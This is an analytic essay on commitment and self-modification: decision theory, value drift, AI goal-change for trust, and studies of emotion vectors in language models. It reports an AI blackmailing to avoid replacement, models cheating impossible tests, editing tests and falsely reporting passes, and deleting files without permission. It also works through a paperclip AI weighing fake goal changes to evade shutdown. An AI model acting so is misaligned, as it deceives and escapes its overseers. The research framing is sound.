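This matters most for commitments that fall due far in the future. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 6 that is 39 steps away counts as less than 0.1 today. An agent with an error of 0.1 might therefore accept an edit that makes it break a distant promise, although it would reject the same edit if the promise were due tomorrow.

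Commitments to act in unlikely circumstances are also vulnerable. Suppose, to adapt an example from Tětek and colleagues, that an edit makes the agent act badly forever after an observation that has a 1 percent chance of occurring. The agent loses 9 if the observation occurs, but the expected loss is only 0.09, so the agent may accept the edit. Threats are vulnerable in this way because an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. The agent may lose its resolve to retaliate with little change in its calculations.

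All these figures describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that agents of this kind need not do so badly. If the discounting reflects what really matters, there is little cause for concern, since the losses come when the agent's utility counts for almost nothing. But designers may make an agent discount simply because planning for the distant future is too hard. They would then care about the later losses even though the agent barely does. Knowing about its own weakness might not help the agent, because its reasoning about that weakness would be subject to the same error. The model also leaves out any human who could step in and correct the agent.

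### Gandhi and the pills

An agent can also lose its values through a series of edits that it accepts knowingly. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* with a story about Gandhi. Gandhi refuses $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer, because he doesn't want anyone to die. Someone then offers him $1 million to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to kill by only 1 percent. He accepts, because he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. Then he gets the same offer again.

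Alexander supposes that each Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5 percentage points less reluctant. The original Gandhi plans to take five pills and stop at 95 percent. But the 95-percent Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he is comfortable with 90 percent. He takes five more, and the pattern repeats until Gandhi has no reluctance left. Each edit he accepted was acceptable by the values he had at the time.

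Whether foresight prevents this depends on who has it. Suppose there are 100 pills on offer, and that at first only the original Gandhi looks ahead. He realizes that his successors will each take the next few pills without thinking further, so taking the first pill will lead to taking all 100. He should therefore refuse the first pill, which means he gets nothing.

Suppose that every Gandhi looks ahead and knows that the others will too. We can work backwards from the end. A Gandhi with five or fewer pills left takes them all, because he can't fall more than 5 points. A Gandhi who has taken 94 has six left. If he takes one, he will take the rest and end up 6 points lower, so he stops. That makes 94 a stopping point, and by the same reasoning so are 88, 82 and every sixth number down to 4. The original Gandhi can therefore safely take four pills, because the man he becomes will refuse a fifth,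 knowing that it would lead to the tenth.

| Who looks ahead | Pills taken | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | $100 million |
| Only the original Gandhi | 0 | $0 |
| Every Gandhi | 4 | $4 million |
| Nobody needs to, because a penalty enforces a limit of five | 5 | $5 million |

The last row is Alexander's solution. Gandhi could swear an oath, or hand his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The 95-percent Gandhi would like to move the limit to 90 percent, so the limit has to be one he can't move.

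Foresight is unreliable without such a limit. If Gandhi were offered 98 pills instead of 100, he would have to stop after two. If he didn't know how many there were, he couldn't work backwards from the last one, and an agent that can edit itself will seldom know which edit is the last. The calculation also assumes that the pills don't impair his foresight.

The slide occurs when an agent judges each edit as if no others will follow. A realistic agent avoids it by valuing an edit by everything that will follow from it, including later edits. In Everitt and colleagues' model, such an agent can even choose a successor that will refuse further pills, which gives it the limit of five without a friend's help.

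Small edits to a conscience may be especially tempting because they often don't change behavior at first. Suppose an agent counts a broken promise as a loss of 10 and would gain 6 by breaking one. If it lowers the 10 by 0.5 at a time, perhaps to worry less, it still keeps its promises after seven edits, and anyone checking its conduct up to that point would find no change. After the eighth edit it is indifferent, and after the ninth it breaks its promises.

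### When the test misses the damage

Checking can fail even when nobody's values change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) describes a program that improves itself and accepts an update only if it raises the program's score on a timed test. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the original program can solve them all, but too slowly to score. Each update makes the program solve one more task quickly but leaves it unable to solve another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5.

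The test can't detect the loss, even without deception or bad luck, because the lost abilities took longer to use than the time limit allowed. An agent that tested its edits by checking whether it still kept its promises over the next week could similarly lose its willingness to keep promises that last a year. Moser and colleagues recommend retesting periodically with a longer limit, which would reveal the damage.

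They also prove that no automatic test can be perfect if the programs it examines can do anything a computer can. For any test that always finishes, there is a program that runs the test on itself, then behaves badly if the test approves it and well if the test rejects it. A test can avoid approving any bad updates, for instance by requiring a mathematical proof that each update is an improvement, but it will then reject infinitely many good ones.

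### Agents that trust their successors

An agent that acts only on what it can prove may be unable to approve even a successor just like itself. To show that the successor will act well, the agent has to trust the successor's proofs, which use the same reasoning as its own. But by Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a consistent system of the usual kind can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

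*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and philosophy, become inconsistent once agents can reason about their own reasoning in this way. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency.

Another approach is to reason with probabilities instead of proofs, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) do in *Understanding Trust*. They say an agent trusts its successor if it would not prefer to modify the successor when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them trusts its later selves to keep them. *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of the research project, identifies self-trust as the bottleneck in avoiding harmful edits.

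The agents they study follow updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face, even if another action is better now. In a standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss. An updateless agent pays anyway, because the policy of paying was worth $45 on average before the toss.

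In the promise game with a partner who can predict the agent, a policy of keeping the promise is worth 10 and a policy of breaking it is worth 5. An updateless agent therefore keeps the promise, even after its partner has trusted it and it could get 16 by cheating. In Frank's example of the stolen briefcase, it would sue the thief at a loss of $100 if a policy of suing had been the best deterrent. It needs neither guilt nor anger to do these things, so its commitments don't depend on feelings that it could edit away.

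Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-editing. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on how the agent behaves, not on how it thinks. For any policy that includes self-edits, there is then an equally good one that produces the same behavior without them. Unlike Everitt and colleagues' condition, this assumption allows for partners who predict what the agent will do, but it still excludes partners who would reward or punish an agent for having a particular feeling, regardless of its conduct.

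They don't find this result very satisfying. An agent that has settled every choice in advance isn't really trusting anyone, and no realistic agent could do that. Trust is more useful when the agent can't predict exactly what its successor will do, perhaps because the successor knows more.

They therefore also consider an agent that makes one choice at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red the other time, it will press red now, and may end up with $5 instead of $10. An agent with problems like this has a reason to edit itself.

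By assuming such problems away, Demski and colleagues can prove that the agent won't want to edit itself, but they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable". They then look for weaker assumptions, and describe their results as sketches. The difficulty resembles Gandhi's, since an agent that expects its later selves to go wrong may have good reason to go wrong now. If a promise takes many separate acts to fulfil, an agent that doubts it will perform the later ones has less reason to begin.

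## Agents that change themselves in order to be believed

An agent that protects its goals will keep any commitments those goals support. But sometimes it will want to make a commitment that its present goals would later lead it to break. It may then have a reason to change those goals, so self-editing can also allow commitments that would otherwise be impossible.

### The robber and the drug

Derek Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) discusses a case he named after Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Obeying might not save them, because the robber may kill the whole family to make his own capture less likely. So the man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. The man is also in no state to call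 the police, which gives the robber less reason to kill him.

The drug helps only if the robber knows about it. In one version, Parfit supposes that the robber watches the man take it and knows what it does. The effect also has to last until the robber leaves, but it shouldn't be permanent. Parfit remarks that if the man had to choose one state for the rest of his life, he would do better to stay sane and hand over his gold.

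In Schelling's example of the house, a small payment to the third party could release the buyer from his bet. The drugged man is harder to release. Even if he had an antidote in his pocket, no threat could persuade him to take it, so the robber would have to force it on him.

While he is drugged, the man also beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit thinks that taking the drug was rational but that these acts are still irrational.

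### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the philosopher Gregory Kavka considers whether someone can form an intention just because they would be rewarded for having it. He imagines a billionaire who offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks your intention. If it detects the intention, the money is in your account by 10 a.m., and you can keep it whether or not you drink the toxin.

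Forming this intention is harder than it looks. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so you expect to decide against drinking, which means you don't really intend to drink. Planning to intend it tonight and change your mind tomorrow doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink either. Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control, because our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

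You could solve the toxin puzzle by hiring a hitman to kill you unless you drink the toxin, but the contract forbids outside incentives. It also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or making yourself forget the relevant facts. Self-editing is a lot like hypnosis, so the billionaire might refuse to pay an agent that edited itself. What follows assumes that he allows self-editing.

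Installing a bare intention might not be enough, because the agent would still have no reason to drink and might drop the intention as soon as it reconsidered. It would do better to install a desire to drink. If it counts a day's illness as a $10,000 loss, a desire that makes drinking worth $20,000 to it will outweigh the illness. The agent then intends to drink, wins the money and drinks. By its original values, it is $990,000 better off.

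The agent would gain another $10,000 if it could remove the desire after the money arrived and before it drank. Whether this works depends on what it expects at midnight.

| What will happen to the desire before the time to drink | Intends to drink at midnight | Wins the money | Drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent will judge by the new desire and keep it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent will judge by its old values and remove it | No | No | No |
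| A timer will remove it, and the agent knows this and can't stop it | No | No | No |
| A timer will remove it, but the agent has forgotten the timer | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent that always judges edits by its original values can't win the money. It knows at midnight that it will delete the desire in the morning, so the scanner detects a desire to drink but no intention of drinking. Ann's second edit, in the game where players chose their emotions, failed for the same reason. Only the agent that has forgotten its timer gets the money and stays well.

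In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the billionaire pays for the intention to drink the toxin, whether or not the person later drinks it. But a partner who relies on a promise needs the promised act. An agent could give itself the motivation to keep a promise, set a timer to remove that motivation, and forget the timer. It would then promise sincerely and still fail to do what it promised.

### Keeping a promise without changing desires

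David Gauthier thinks a rational agent can win the million without editing itself. As the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* that it pays to acquire a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, and that it is then rational to act on it. This is the constrained maximization that Ross and Dumouchel thought they saw in Frank's work.

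Gauthier (1994) develops the idea in *Assure and Threaten* with an example about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbor's a week later. Both would do better by harvesting together. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his neighbor has helped him, he will gain nothing by helping in return. If he considers only future gains, he can't sincerely promise to help, and he is too poor a liar to convince his neighbor with an insincere promise, so each of them harvests alone.

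Gauthier's solution is to compare the whole courses of action that the farmer can choose. The farmer can't choose to promise sincerely and then break his word, because a sincere promise involves intending to keep it. He can either promise and keep his word or not promise, and the first is better for him. When the time comes to help, he should therefore ask whether keeping the promise leaves him better off than if he had never made it. An agent that follows this rule keeps its word in the promise game and would also drink the toxin.

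This test doesn't require people to keep every promise. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend tomorrow, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He may break that promise, because he would have been better off not making it. But suppose he offers $100 for something worth that much to him, then learns that the seller would have taken $50. He still has to pay the $100, because paying leaves him no worse off than if he had offered nothing.

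Threats usually fail the test, because carrying out a threat that hasn't worked leaves the person worse off than if they had never made it. Gauthier admits that this undercuts his earlier defense of nuclear deterrence. He allows threats that belong to a worthwhile policy, such as a firm's policy of retaliating whenever competitors cut prices. But no such policy could include a threat so disastrous that carrying it out would outweigh everything the policy had gained. The updateless agents from the last section go further, since they would carry out even a failed threat of that kind if the policy had been a good bet beforehand.

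The main objection, from Parfit, is that a disposition can be rational to acquire but irrational to act on. He imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom has a bomb and always carries out his threats. The other escapes being his slave by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then the first man forgets this change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse. He later said we needn't stick to a disposition once we learn that acquiring it made our lives worse.

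Parfit then adds that the disposition has already saved the man's life once, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition was still good for the man overall, so Gauthier's revised view implies that the man should refuse to hand over the coconut, even though he will die as a result. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

Gauthier could reply that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it still benefits us. But then he could no longer defend keeping every promise. Being trustworthy helps us while we are negotiating. After the other side has done its part, we may do better to stop being trustworthy, in Parfit's words, "even if only for just long enough to break our promise".

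Gauthier's agent changes how it deliberates but keeps its old desires, which give it a reason to change back once others have relied on it. MacIntosh (2013) calls this the reversion problem in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, also rejects Gauthier's argument for drinking the toxin.

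According to MacIntosh, Gauthier answered in correspondence that an agent whose commitments would lapse in this way doesn't deliberate in the most advantageous way. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what would stop the commitments from lapsing. Most people can't change how they deliberate whenever it suits them, so Gauthier's account may describe their promises fairly well. But a self-editing agent's partner would need some reason to think the agent will keep deliberating in the same way.

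MacIntosh's own solution is for the agent to change its desires first. If it needs to make a promise, it should come to care more about keeping promises than about its original goal. It will then most want to keep its word.

### A paperclip maker that changes its goal

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, tell a similar story about an artificial agent. It wants only to maximize the number of paperclips, and it has raised its own intelligence to roughly the human level. Its programmers fear that it will one day turn them into paperclips, but they also expect it to make them rich and famous. Before deciding whether to switch it off, they ask it what could be done to ease their fears. The story continues as follows:

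1. The AI considers promising to look after the programmers. But if its goal stayed the same, it would break this promise once it no longer feared shutdown, and the programmers would probably realize that.
2. It considers pretending to change its goal, but thinks the programmers are too likely to catch it.
3. It therefore really changes its goal, giving equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. It expects to make more paperclips this way than it otherwise would.
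4. Other people still have reason to fear it, so it changes its goal again. It now gives one third of the weight each to paperclips, the programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity.
5. The programmers read about the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is too powerful for anyone to stop. To reassure them, it rewrites its code so that people can understand its goals more easily.
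6. To deter blackmailers, it gives itself an enormous dislike of giving in to them, and makes sure they know about it.

Eventually the AI becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but by then it doesn't want to.

Whether an AI should deceive people or really change depends on how good it is at deception. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI that avoids shutdown would make 100 units of paperclips if it kept its goal and 50 if it changed it. If pretending would work 10 percent of the time and a real change would satisfy the programmers 80 percent of the time, pretending is worth 10 units and changing is worth 40. But if pretending would work 60 percent of the time, it is worth 60 units, and the AI should pretend. The argument therefore applies best to an AI that can edit itself but isn't very good at fooling people.

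Miller and colleagues think that an AI will usually want to change its goal only if it expects the change to be good by its old goal, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goal. Keeping the old goal and behaving as if it had the new one may not be enough, because others may respond to the goal itself. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot you unless you change what you want. Merely acting differently wouldn't satisfy him. The goal-preservation theorem doesn't rule out such cases, because it assumes that nobody responds to the agent's motives.

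The ability to edit goals also makes reputation less useful. An AI that broke a promise in public could win back trust by giving itself a strong dislike of breaking promises. It would therefore lose less by cheating, and others would have less reason to rely on its concern for its reputation. If people knew an AI could make itself honest, they might also become suspicious if it didn't.

Even so, an AI wouldn't always want to make itself incapable of lying. Suppose it defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if he can't tell which it is. If the AI can't lie, it will announce that a strong castle is strong, so the attacker will infer from its silence that the castle is weak. Suppose also that the AI loses 2 in a raid and 10 if the castle is destroyed. It then loses 5 on average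 if it can't lie, but only 2 if it is a known liar, because the attacker can't tell which castle he faces and always raids.

Miller and colleagues present their argument as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might care only about paperclips. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that this is true in every environment, from a weak version, that almost every combination is possible in some environment.

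They reject the strong version. A more intelligent AI will better understand which goals would make others treat it well, so the goals it ends up with will depend partly on its intelligence. But the weak version still holds, because an AI that is far more powerful than everyone else has no need to change its goals. At the other extreme, AIs might compete so fiercely that any slight disadvantage would be fatal. Each might then give up nearly all of its original goal, and they might even end up with almost the same goals.

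This challenge is smaller than it may sound. Bostrom claimed only that the combinations are possible "in principle", which is closer to the weak version. Miller and colleagues say that nothing in their analysis weakens the case that advanced AI is dangerous.

### What would make the change binding

The programmers are safe only if the AI keeps its new goal once it is powerful enough to do as it likes. This depends partly on whether it judges later edits by its old goal or its new one. Miller and colleagues imagine two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks. So that they can trust each other, each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. Suppose the thumbtack maker then hands over some of its factories. The paperclip maker would now change back and use the factories to make only paperclips if it judged by its old goal, but it has no reason to do so if it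 judges by its new one.

But deciding by the new goal alone is risky for the original agent. In the example, the two AIs meet a third that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their mixed goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace would outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maker now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. Like Gandhi with his pills, it accepted each change because of the values it had at the time.

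To prevent this, it could have given itself a strong dislike of any later change that would be a loss by its original goal. Its partner could accept this as long as later changes also had to be good by the mixed goal. The partner would have reason to worry if a change only had to be good by the original goal, because that would allow changing back. Miller and colleagues note that others will trust an AI less if its past goals have made its present one easier to change.

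An AI would also benefit if others wrongly believed that it had changed for good. It might really change its goal but hide a program that later restored the old one, like the forgotten timer in the toxin puzzle. After the change, it wouldn't want the old goal back. The AI in the story therefore spends a lot of effort searching for such a program, since its earlier self might have given it false memories, and even briefly considers destroying itself to be safe. An AI that expects to spend effort guarding against a reversal finds changing less attractive, and people who fear a reversal are less willing to trust the change.

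Some commitments include protection against second thoughts. In *Commitment*, Skyrms (2008) points out that the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* is designed to explode if anyone tampers with it, so that its builders won't disable it after an attack. An AI could protect its new goal in a similar way, but others would have to check that there was no way around the protection.

They would also have to check the goal itself. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could show each other their code, or submit it to a program that reveals only their goals. An AI's actions would also reveal something about what it wants. But people would need to know how the AI measures each thing it values, as well as how much weight it gives it. An AI that gives equal weight to paperclips and human welfare won't necessarily devote equal resources to them. If a ton of steel adds more value as paperclips than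 as hospital beds by the AI's measures, it may make only paperclips.

### Whether a superintelligence would keep an old deal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think people should not rely on such commitments. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* considers an AI that doesn't care what humans want but is still weak enough for humans to shut down. Under the proposed deal, they would let it grow into a superintelligence, and in exchange it would use a significant share of the universe's resources to give them a wonderful future.

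They expect the AI to break this deal because it probably won't value keeping promises for its own sake. They think humans evolved a dislike of cheating because the benefits of a good reputation lie far in the future, and a simple feeling was easier for evolution to produce than a tendency to keep only the promises that benefit them. Training is unlikely to give an AI the same feeling. Even if training produced some preference about promises, a superintelligence would probably satisfy it in a strange way that didn't help people. The AI would also have no practical reason to keep its word, since nobody would be able to punish it.

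The AI in Miller and colleagues' story needs neither honor nor fear of punishment, because it has changed what it wants. But another argument from Yudkowsky and Soares still applies to it. Even if an AI could bind itself, humans couldn't tell whether it had done so or was lying or mistaken. They compare this to buying a used car worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. At $8,000, you should buy it only if you think it has more than an 80 percent chance of working. A dishonest seller who sees that you can't tell will bring out a broken car. Similarly, an AI might keep its deals only with those who can tell whether it will keep them.

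Yudkowsky and Soares think it wouldn't help if the AI offered people tools for reading its mind or worked with them to build safeguards. A very intelligent AI could design the tools to mislead people or make the safeguards easy to bypass, and a less intelligent one might be wrong about what it will do once it becomes more intelligent.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a weak AI may be unable to make promises on behalf of the superintelligence it becomes, just as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. This comparison is less convincing if the AI has really changed its goal and can control its own development, because it would then try to keep the new goal as it grew. But a young AI may not understand its own goals very well, and small mistakes in its edits could add up. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep their deals. Their argument is about an AI that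 later becomes far more powerful than the people it made the deal with.

They think superintelligences could make binding deals with each other. Researchers at their institute designed a program called FairBot, which plays the prisoner's dilemma against programs whose code it can read. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two FairBots will cooperate even when different programmers have written them separately and their code looks nothing alike. Neither has to change its goal, because each can prove that the other will cooperate. Humans can't use this method, because they can't read an AI's mind well enough, let alone predict what it will decide as a superintelligence.

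Miller and colleagues also assume that others can partly observe the AI's goal, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether humans could observe it well enough. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that they can't, an AI has little reason to change its goal to win people's trust. People would trust it no more after a real change than after a fake one, and the fake one would serve its original goal better.

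## Emotion-like states in Claude and other language models

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people can read an AI's mind well enough to rely on its commitments. Researchers can already read and change some of what happens inside a language model, and some of their findings resemble emotion. An affect-like state influences an artificial system's behavior as an emotion would, whether or not the system feels anything. If current models have affect-like states, those states may affect how well the models keep to their rules.

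### 171 emotion vectors

The main evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who feel that emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. They call the result an emotion vector.

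Researchers can measure how active a vector is while the model reads or writes. They can also add the vector to the model's activity to push the model towards the state the vector represents, which is called steering. The amount added is a fraction of the activity's usual size.

The vectors seem to respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the amount. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. This test is important because recognizing emotions in stories may take little more than vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that a much cruder method, which averages fixed numerical codes for the words and ignores their context, can identify the emotion in a story even when the story never names it.

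Steering provides better evidence that the vectors matter. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.5 raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector at the same strength lowered it by 303. In chess, a player rated 212 points above an opponent wins about 77 percent of the time.

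### Blackmail and impossible tests

In one experiment, Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. According to Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22 percent of the time in scenarios like this. The released version rarely does so. The "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and chose blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails.

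Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the rate of blackmail rose to 72 percent when researchers steered the model towards desperation and away from calm, and fell to zero when they did the reverse.

Other emotions had less straightforward effects. Moderate anger made blackmail more common, but under strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair. This ruined the threat, which depended on keeping the affair secret. Steering the model away from nervousness also increased blackmail, perhaps because it made the model less hesitant.

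The second experiment used programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one, Claude had to add up lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that works only for such lists. The "desperate" vector rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed. Steering towards desperation made cheating more common, and steering towards calm made it less common.

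### Desperation that does not show

When the researchers steered Claude away from calm, it cheated while writing outbursts in capital letters and remarks such as "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" Steering towards desperation increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning looked composed and methodical.

Frank's theory requires a visible sign, such as a blush, of the feeling that supports a commitment. In a language model, a state that undermines rule-keeping can be strong while the text shows no sign of it, which is a problem for anyone who judges the model's reliability by its tone.

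The researchers had added this desperation artificially, though, and desperation that arises without steering often does show in the model's text. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which a broken tool returned nothing 847 times in a row. The "desperate" vector gradually became more active, and the model wrote "This is getting desperate" in a code comment. The tone of a model's text is therefore some evidence of its state, but weaker evidence when the text is composed than when it is agitated.

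Someone who can measure a model's emotion vectors doesn't have to rely on its tone, but most people who deal with a model see only its text. Anthropic suggests watching for spikes in the desperation vector as an early warning. It also advises against training models to suppress emotional expression, since they might learn to hide the emotional state instead of losing it.

Even a direct measurement soon goes out of date. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. They found no persistent activity that amounts to a lasting mood, although the model can recover an earlier emotion by attending to earlier text. An agent's calm when it accepts a rule is therefore weak evidence of its state after twenty failed attempts to follow it.

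### Larger open models

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in Qwen3.6-27B, a model that anyone can download. They gave it programming tasks with contradictory tests and told it not to change the tests. It usually cheated by editing them anyway. Besides the desperation vector, they tried one for a task going badly, derived from stories about jobs such as tuning a piano. None of the stories involved cheating. The table shows how often the model cheated on two tasks at a dose of 0.25.

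| Vector | First task, steering away (97% unsteered) | Second task, steering towards (41% unsteered) |
|---|---|---|
| Task going badly | 39% | 87% |
| Desperation | 64% | 83% |
| Nostalgia | 83% | – |
| Random | no change | – |

The desperation results agree with Anthropic's. But steering away from nostalgia also reduced cheating somewhat, so part of the effect may not be specific to desperation.

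When the researchers steered away from the "going badly" vector at this dose, the model still recognized that the tests were impossible. In the runs where it didn't cheat, it kept submitting honest attempts until it reached the limit. When they steered towards the vector, it gave up on honest attempts sooner. The rule and the model's understanding of the problem were the same in both cases, but the model was more stable when steered away from the vector, in that it resisted the temptation to cheat for longer.

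At a dose of 0.5, steering away eliminated cheating, but for a bad reason: in 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that it had passed a test it had just failed. Counting only broken rules would have made it look perfectly reliable. A check of its programming ability wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it solved the ordinary version of the task in all 20 runs.

The researchers also measured the state without steering. Over the ten turns before the model cheated, the "going badly" signal rose from 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the size of the model's activity, and after cheating it fell to 0.8 percent. It hardly changed in runs where the model didn't cheat. But 73 percent of those runs reached, at some point, the level at which other runs cheated, so there is no fixed level at which the model always cheats. The steering doses were also about ten times larger than the natural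 rise, which suggests that the state accounts for only part of the cheating without steering.

Results from other models were mixed. Gemma-4-31B cheated in 42 percent of runs unsteered, 56 percent when steered towards the "going badly" vector, and 20 percent when steered away from it at the highest strength. On a business task where it could copy a competitor's work, steering with this vector or the desperation vector made no difference. The instructions didn't make clear whether copying was allowed, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the state matters when a model knowingly breaks a rule. In GPT-OSS-20B, steering away from the "going badly" vector reduced cheating from 18.7 to 4 percent, but steering towards it didn't increase cheating.

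### When calm made cheating more common

A test on a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, suggests the opposite. An independent researcher reported it in *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against AI-assisted writing. In the main scenario, the model has failed a programming task seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. It can cheat by changing a setting so that its solution counts as verified. The post's main comparison of emotion steering covers this way of cheating and two of the three others in the post.

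| How the model could cheat | Unsteered | Towards calm and confidence | Away from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark its own solution as verified | 26% | 44% | 4% |
| Copy a stored answer | 46% | 8% | 0% |
| Report a false success to a website | 56% | 43% | – |

The evidence for the increase from 26 to 44 percent is fairly weak. With 50 runs in each condition, a standard test indicates that a difference that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. The fall to 4 percent is much harder to attribute to chance. The researcher used a language model to classify runs as cheating or not, and its classifications matched a second model's only moderately well.

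Calm and confidence did not increase cheating on the other two tasks. On the second, steering in either direction reduced it, perhaps simply because the steering disrupted the model. So the result doesn't show that calm generally makes even this model less reliable. It still conflicts with the finding that calm reduced cheating in Claude, and there are several possible explanations.

First, the two experiments may not have changed the same state. Steering Gemma towards calm alone left its cheating rate at 22 percent in the main scenario, and the rate rose only when the researcher added confidence. The vectors for calm and confidence also pointed in nearly the same direction, which suggests that both mostly captured pleasantness. The confidence vector came from stories that contrasted confident characters with anxious ones, so steering towards it may have removed some hesitation. That would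 fit Anthropic's finding that Claude blackmailed more when it was less nervous.

Second, calm may help with some temptations and make others worse. Anthropic steered an earlier version of Mythos Preview in situations where it had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. Steering it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and do more damage, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Anthropic suspects that pleasant states push the model to act and unpleasant ones make it stop and think. If so, calm would help a model that cheats under pressure but harm one that breaks rules through carelessness. This doesn't fully explain the Gemma result, because that model had also failed repeatedly and faced a threat.

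Third, the models differ greatly in size, and the doses may not be comparable. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects of emotion in Qwen3-8B do not simply grow with the dose. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to test both models with matching vectors, doses and tasks.

The Gemma post also contains a warning about checking a model's state before trusting it. The researcher trained detectors to predict cheating from the model's activity just before it began to answer. The detectors seemed accurate in the conditions they were trained on, but did no better than chance in new ones.

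### Emotion in economic games

If emotion vectors worked as emotions do in people, they should also affect bargaining and trust. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered 23 small models towards six emotions in seven games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game. Steering changed the models' choices, but often not in the way the same emotions would change people's.

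Random vectors changed choices about as much as emotion vectors did. In Qwen2.5-3B, emotion vectors shifted choices by an average of 20 percent of the possible range, and random vectors by 21 percent. But emotion vectors produced a net shift of 3.5 percent in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with 0.3 percent for random vectors. Most of the change therefore probably came from disturbing the model in general rather than from the specific emotion. The Gemma 3 models showed almost no net shift in the human direction.

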